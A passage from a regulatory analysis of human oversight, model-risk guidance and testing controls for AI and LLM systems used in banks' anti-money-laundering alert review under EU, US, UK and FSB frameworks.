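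### The AI Act and its exception for fraud detection

The AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they may not apply to most anti-money-laundering tools. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
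- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system.

Under Article 26, the firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act is unusual among laws in explicitly mentioning automation bias. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), which is a weaker goal than accuracy. If a provider displays a warning that the model can be wrong, a reviewer might read it every morning and still approve wrong verdicts, as the experiments on nominal review suggest. Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation is more demanding in this respect, because the intervention it requires must ensure an accurate decision.

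Whether Article 14 applies depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses. UK Finance, a British industry body, notes that the list does not mention anti-money-laundering systems. The nearest entry covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. A tool that looks for money mules does not assess creditworthiness, so it falls outside this entry even if money laundering does not count as fraud.

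The exception matters more for a system used for both purposes, such as one that produces a single risk score for loans and money laundering. Money laundering means hiding the proceeds of any crime, not only fraud, so the bank could not safely rely on the exception. The bank would also have a problem under Article 76(4) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which forbids commercial use of personal data processed under that regulation.

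Another entry covers certain systems that law enforcement authorities use, or that others use on their behalf. Banks' monitoring probably falls outside it, although one could argue otherwise from Privacy First's description of banks as carrying out a public task. Banks monitor customers under their own legal duty, not on instructions from the police in each case. The Act's preamble also says that financial intelligence units, the authorities that receive SARs, fall outside the law enforcement entry when they carry out administrative analysis, so it would be odd for the entry to cover a bank's earlier review of the same payments.

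Most anti-money-laundering tools are therefore probably not high-risk, and Article 14 does not bind the firms that make or use them. Customers also lack other protections, including the Act's right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. Brewczyńska, in *Combatting financial crime with AI* (2026), finds that the drafters of the two laws seem to have coordinated little, and examines how the resulting gaps may weaken the AI Act's human rights protections. She identifies inconsistencies in how the laws define an AI system, assess risk and set terms for human oversight.

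The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions about customers but "adequate human oversight" before banks share information generated by AI. It defines neither phrase. The AI Act refers to systems that people can "effectively" oversee. The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation cites the AI Act for the definition of an AI system, but gives the Act's number as "2024/xxx", a placeholder from before the Act had one.

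An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A bank with a high-risk lending model and an LLM that screens applicants will therefore have to comply with Article 76(5) almost five months before Article 14.

One ban in the AI Act could affect money-laundering monitoring more than Article 14 does. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. In Principle's *Monitoring fraud under the Artificial Intelligence Act* warns that the ban may call into question standard practices in financial services, particularly the monitoring of money-laundering risk. The concern is plausible because profiling can include the automated analysis of someone's economic behaviour.

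The ban does not apply to AI that supports a person's assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. A model that helps an analyst trace stolen money from a victim to a customer's account should qualify for this exception. The ban is much more likely to cover a model that gives a new customer a high risk score because of her age and nationality, before she has made any payments. Adding a human reviewer might not bring that model within the exception, because the reviewer would have no facts about a crime to assess.

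## American and British supervisors: model guidance and doubts about human review

American bank supervisors have dealt with automated decisions mainly through guidance on how banks manage their models, whereas European law gives rights directly to the customer. From 2011 the main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued together. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a version that does not cover LLMs.

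### What SR 11-7 expected of banks

Model risk is the chance that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Under SR 11-7, developers had to document a model's theory, assumptions and limits. Validators independent of the developers then had to judge whether the design made sense, compare the model's outputs with what later happened, and keep watching for signs that it no longer worked.

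In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) compared the American guidance, SR 11-7, with model guidance from four other countries. They note that under SR 11-7, staff who used a model should be able to question its assumptions when its outputs did not seem to make sense. If a vendor kept a model's workings secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs to see how the output moves, and on comparisons with other models.

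SR 11-7 also introduced banks to the term "effective challenge", which the agencies still use. It means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. The people who ran U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests lacked that standing, because managers could ignore the results.

In 2021 the agencies added a statement on how the guidance applied to banks' anti-money-laundering systems, and the OCC published a handbook for examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook covered models whose design was hard to evaluate and called for a judgement on whether each was explainable enough for its use.

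### What replaced it

The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the 2011 guidance, the 2021 anti-money-laundering statement and the handbook on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main parts of validation but is looser in several ways. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

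They also narrowed what counts as a model. The definition now covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, and a footnote leaves out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Applied to systems like those described earlier, the definition gives an odd result:

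| System | Covered by the 2026 guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that adds up cash deposits over 15 days | No | Fixed rule |
| Boosted trees that score customers as possible money mules | Yes | Statistical model that produces an estimate |
| LLM that clears the alerts or writes the reasons | No | Generative AI |

A bank could find detailed principles for the tree-based models that raise alerts but none for the LLM that clears those alerts, although the LLM is harder to understand and its errors can end an inquiry.

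Withdrawing the 2021 statement removed the advice specific to conventional anti-money-laundering models, but the guidance still covers them. A model that detects money mules fits the definition, and the agencies generally treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others. In April, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on AI "in the near future", covering generative and agentic systems.

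### What still binds an American bank that uses an LLM

The footnote that excludes generative AI also states that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on tools outside the guidance. Another footnote warns that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that lets an LLM clear alerts therefore remains bound by several duties:

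- **Reporting.** A bank must file a SAR even if it only had reason to suspect a crime. Plain signs in the file could meet that test even though the LLM cleared the alert and no employee read the file.
- **A compliance programme.** The Bank Secrecy Act requires internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. An LLM that clears alerts is part of the controls, so the independent testers need to examine it.
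- **Sanctions.** American sanctions law imposes civil liability without proof of fault. A bank that pays a listed company can owe a penalty even if its model was well tested, though good controls may reduce the amount.
- **Orders against the bank itself.** Bank of America, for instance, must test its thresholds and have others validate them.

The OCC's case against Community Federal Savings Bank shows that these duties can apply to automated clearing, whether or not the system counts as a model or uses AI.

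None of these duties requires a person to approve every cleared alert. An American bank can let an LLM clear alerts alone if it can show that its monitoring still works. But the bank and its examiner may disagree about what evidence is enough, because the agencies have not specified this for LLMs.

A cautious bank could apply the new guidance to its LLM anyway. It would validate the model before use, have people outside the monitoring team challenge it, and compare its decisions with outcomes. The agencies accept that for some models, comparing them with other models may be more practical than studying the theory behind their design. An LLM that clears sanctions alerts could be compared with a simple date rule, as in Huyut's experiment.

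### British and international doubts about a human in the loop

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets principles for how banks manage model risk in a statement called SS1/23. Several firms at the Bank of England's 2025 roundtables called these principles pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But participants thought the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop.

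Officials have since expressed similar doubts. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, considered it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. Six months earlier, however, the FCA's Holland had called a human in the loop essential.

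In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) doubted that a person could approve every agent action. She also argued that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed", but she did not describe those frameworks. Her examples were agents that trade in markets or shop for consumers, where a pause for approval may defeat the purpose of using an agent. A money-laundering alert can usually wait a few hours, so the number of alerts is a stronger argument against human review than the need for speed.

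The Bank of England also co-chairs an AI Consortium of people from finance, technology and universities, whose views are their own. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a concern that human review will come under strain as firms move AI agents from the back office to market-facing work. According to the June minutes, members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, which means simulating how a system could fail, including on data it has never seen. Yet one of the consortium's workshops listed a human in the loop among the ways to make generative AI explainable and transparent.

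### Overall accountability and its weaknesses

Suppose a bank makes one executive answerable for an LLM that clears 1,000 alerts a day. She approves each version, decides which alerts it may clear, and receives the test results. Unlike an analyst who approves the verdicts one by one, she can hire staff, change the thresholds or switch the model off, so the person accountable for a fault has the power to fix it.

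But she can answer only for errors that someone finds. Most missed money laundering is never discovered, so she could have a clean record even with a poor model. She also has a motive not to test for missed cases, because finding them costs money and creates evidence against her. U.S. Bank ended its tests under that kind of pressure, and the penalties came four years after it lifted the alert limits. Holding a manager to account afterwards may deter others, but it cannot give investigators the missing reports at the time they could have used them.

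Overall accountability therefore depends on tests that the accountable executive cannot stop without others knowing. It also leaves out customers, who need someone to hear their explanation while the bank is still holding their payment.

The FSB's published proposals are less sceptical of human review than the May headline might suggest. Its consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), presents a human in the loop as one of several forms of oversight, suited to cases where accuracy matters more than speed. The others include intervention only when necessary, a "kill switch" that halts the system, and a right of appeal for customers. The practices would not be binding.

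The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if the person has the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is a useful addition to the European data protection guidelines, which cover ability and authority. An analyst with a quota of alerts to close may have full authority to overrule an LLM but fall behind on the quota by doing so. The draft suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigating those who always approve.

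In one of the FSB's case studies, an AI agent at a large international bank looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, and the fraud team approves every rule before the bank uses it. A person can read and test a proposed rule once, and software then applies it to millions of payments. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the year before, though other changes may account for part of the fall. This arrangement would not suit an LLM that judges each alert afresh, because there would be no fixed rule to approve.

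### How supervisors weigh accuracy against explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take a middle position on models that nobody can fully explain. They want banks to use explanation methods, but list five limits. The examples in the table are invented.

| Limit | How it could affect an alert |
|---|---|
| The explanation is inaccurate | It blames a new recipient, but the model relied on the recipient's country |
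| A small change in the data produces a very different explanation | Lowering one deposit from $9,500 to $9,400 changes the main reason from cash to the age of the account |
| The explanation does not generalise | A pattern that explains alerts on shops fails for charities |
| No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct | SHAP and LIME name different features, and the bank cannot settle which is right |
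| A wrong explanation looks plausible | The reasons cite real payments but would fit the opposite verdict equally well |

LLMs choose words partly at random, so the same alert may receive different answers, and a bank may never learn what data a vendor used for training. Model guidance also tends to give opaque models a higher risk rating, which brings stricter validation, so the demand for explanation is greatest for the models that are hardest to explain. Members of the British consortium similarly complained that banks often rate generative AI as high-risk under SS1/23 and then have little room to adjust the controls to suit how it is used.

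Supervisors differ on whether banks may use models that are hard to explain. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires a bank to fully understand a third-party model before treating it as fit for purpose. Read strictly, this would rule out most commercial LLMs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow a limited waiver for a complex model that falls somewhat short of explainability requirements but performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would have to justify using the model by testing it against simpler alternatives in varied scenarios.

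The waiver would come with safeguards. The bank, and sometimes an outsider, would frequently test whether the model gives stable and repeatable results. The bank would also monitor outputs, manage its data more strictly and increase human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would stop the model in extreme conditions. For uses with serious consequences, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly once flaws appeared. These are views expressed in the paper, not rules. Much of the paper concerns models that calculate a bank's capital.

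The word "unambiguously" makes the waiver difficult to apply to alerts. In Huyut's test, with the faulty cases excluded, Gemma escalated far fewer innocent customers than the date rule but cleared more listed people. Whether it performed better overall depends on how much weight misses are given, and a bank that gave them little weight could make almost any LLM look better. A supervisor would therefore need to set the acceptable miss rate first and compare workload only among the methods that meet it.

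Comparing a complex model with simpler ones may often make a waiver unnecessary, since good interpretable models matched complex ones in several of the financial tests described earlier. The FSB gives an example from a bank's trading business, where developers expected a machine-learning model to outperform the existing non-AI one. It did not do so consistently, its results were less stable than hoped, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

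In its draft, the FSB says that better predictions may justify a less explainable system for some fraud detection, whereas lending and insurance decisions may call for more explanation because of their effect on customers. A system that detects money mules belongs in both groups, because it detects crime but can lead a firm to close an innocent customer's account. The firm could use an opaque score to choose whom to investigate, but require reasons based on the customer's records before closing an account. If extra controls cannot reduce the risk enough, the FSB would have the firm consider a more explainable system, even if it performs worse.

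### Three controls and the evidence they leave

A bank that cannot fully explain its LLM can have a person approve each case, test the outcomes, or limit what the LLM may decide. An examiner would learn something different from each:

| Control | What an examiner can verify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each case | Who decided, when, with what evidence, and how often reviewers changed the verdict | Whether the reviewer checked the case or simply agreed |
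| Outcome testing | Error rates on cases with known answers, against limits fixed in advance | Errors of a kind that the test does not contain |
| Limits on use | Which alerts the LLM could clear, and whether it ever went beyond them | Whether its decisions within the limits were right |

An examiner has to interpret approval records with care, even though they cover every case. If an analyst approved 400 verdicts in an eight-hour shift, she spent an average of at most 72 seconds on each, which is too little to check a long file. But an analyst who works more slowly may still not read the files, and one who approves nearly every verdict could have read them all. Even this control therefore has to be tested with planted cases, a form of outcome testing.

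Outcome testing shows examiners what they most want to know, whether the model's decisions are correct, without requiring them to understand the model. It suits alert clearing better than many other uses of LLMs because a decision to clear or escalate a planted case is either right or wrong. The FSB notes that generative AI is hard to score when several outputs would be acceptable, as with a SAR narrative.

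The size of the test matters more than banks may expect. Suppose a bank will use an LLM only if a test shows, with 95% confidence, that the model clears less than 1% of true matches. Suppose also that the model's real miss rate is 0.5%, so it should pass.

| Planted true matches | Most misses allowed | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

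This good model would usually fail a small test. The bank might then be tempted to repeat the test until the model passed, so an examiner should ask for the results of every attempt. A pass also applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. If the bank planted misspelled names but no false birth dates, a pass is little evidence that the model can catch customers who lie about their age.

Comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes would avoid that problem, and the American guidance expects banks to do so. But a bank seldom learns those outcomes, and the nearest substitute is to reinvestigate a random sample of cleared alerts. The sampled cases are realistic, but few are truly suspicious, so a bank also needs planted cases, which are less realistic but include more suspicious activity.

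Limits on use are the easiest control to verify. A bank might let an LLM clear alerts only on payments under $5,000 to recipients the customer has paid before, and block it from releasing any payment itself. Ordinary software can enforce these conditions, and an examiner can check the logs of every alert for breaches instead of relying on a sample. Limits also contain the damage from errors that testing missed. But criminals can adapt to them. A launderer who learned of the $5,000 limit could split payments to stay below it, as in structuring. The bank would therefore have to apply the limit to a customer's total over time.

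A kill switch is an effective limit only if people can take over the model's work. If the bank in the earlier example, which cut its team to five reviewers, switched its LLM off, 1,000 alerts a day would go unread, so its managers would have a strong reason to leave a faulty model running. An examiner should therefore ask who would review the alerts the day after the model stops, and whether the bank has ever practised working without the model.
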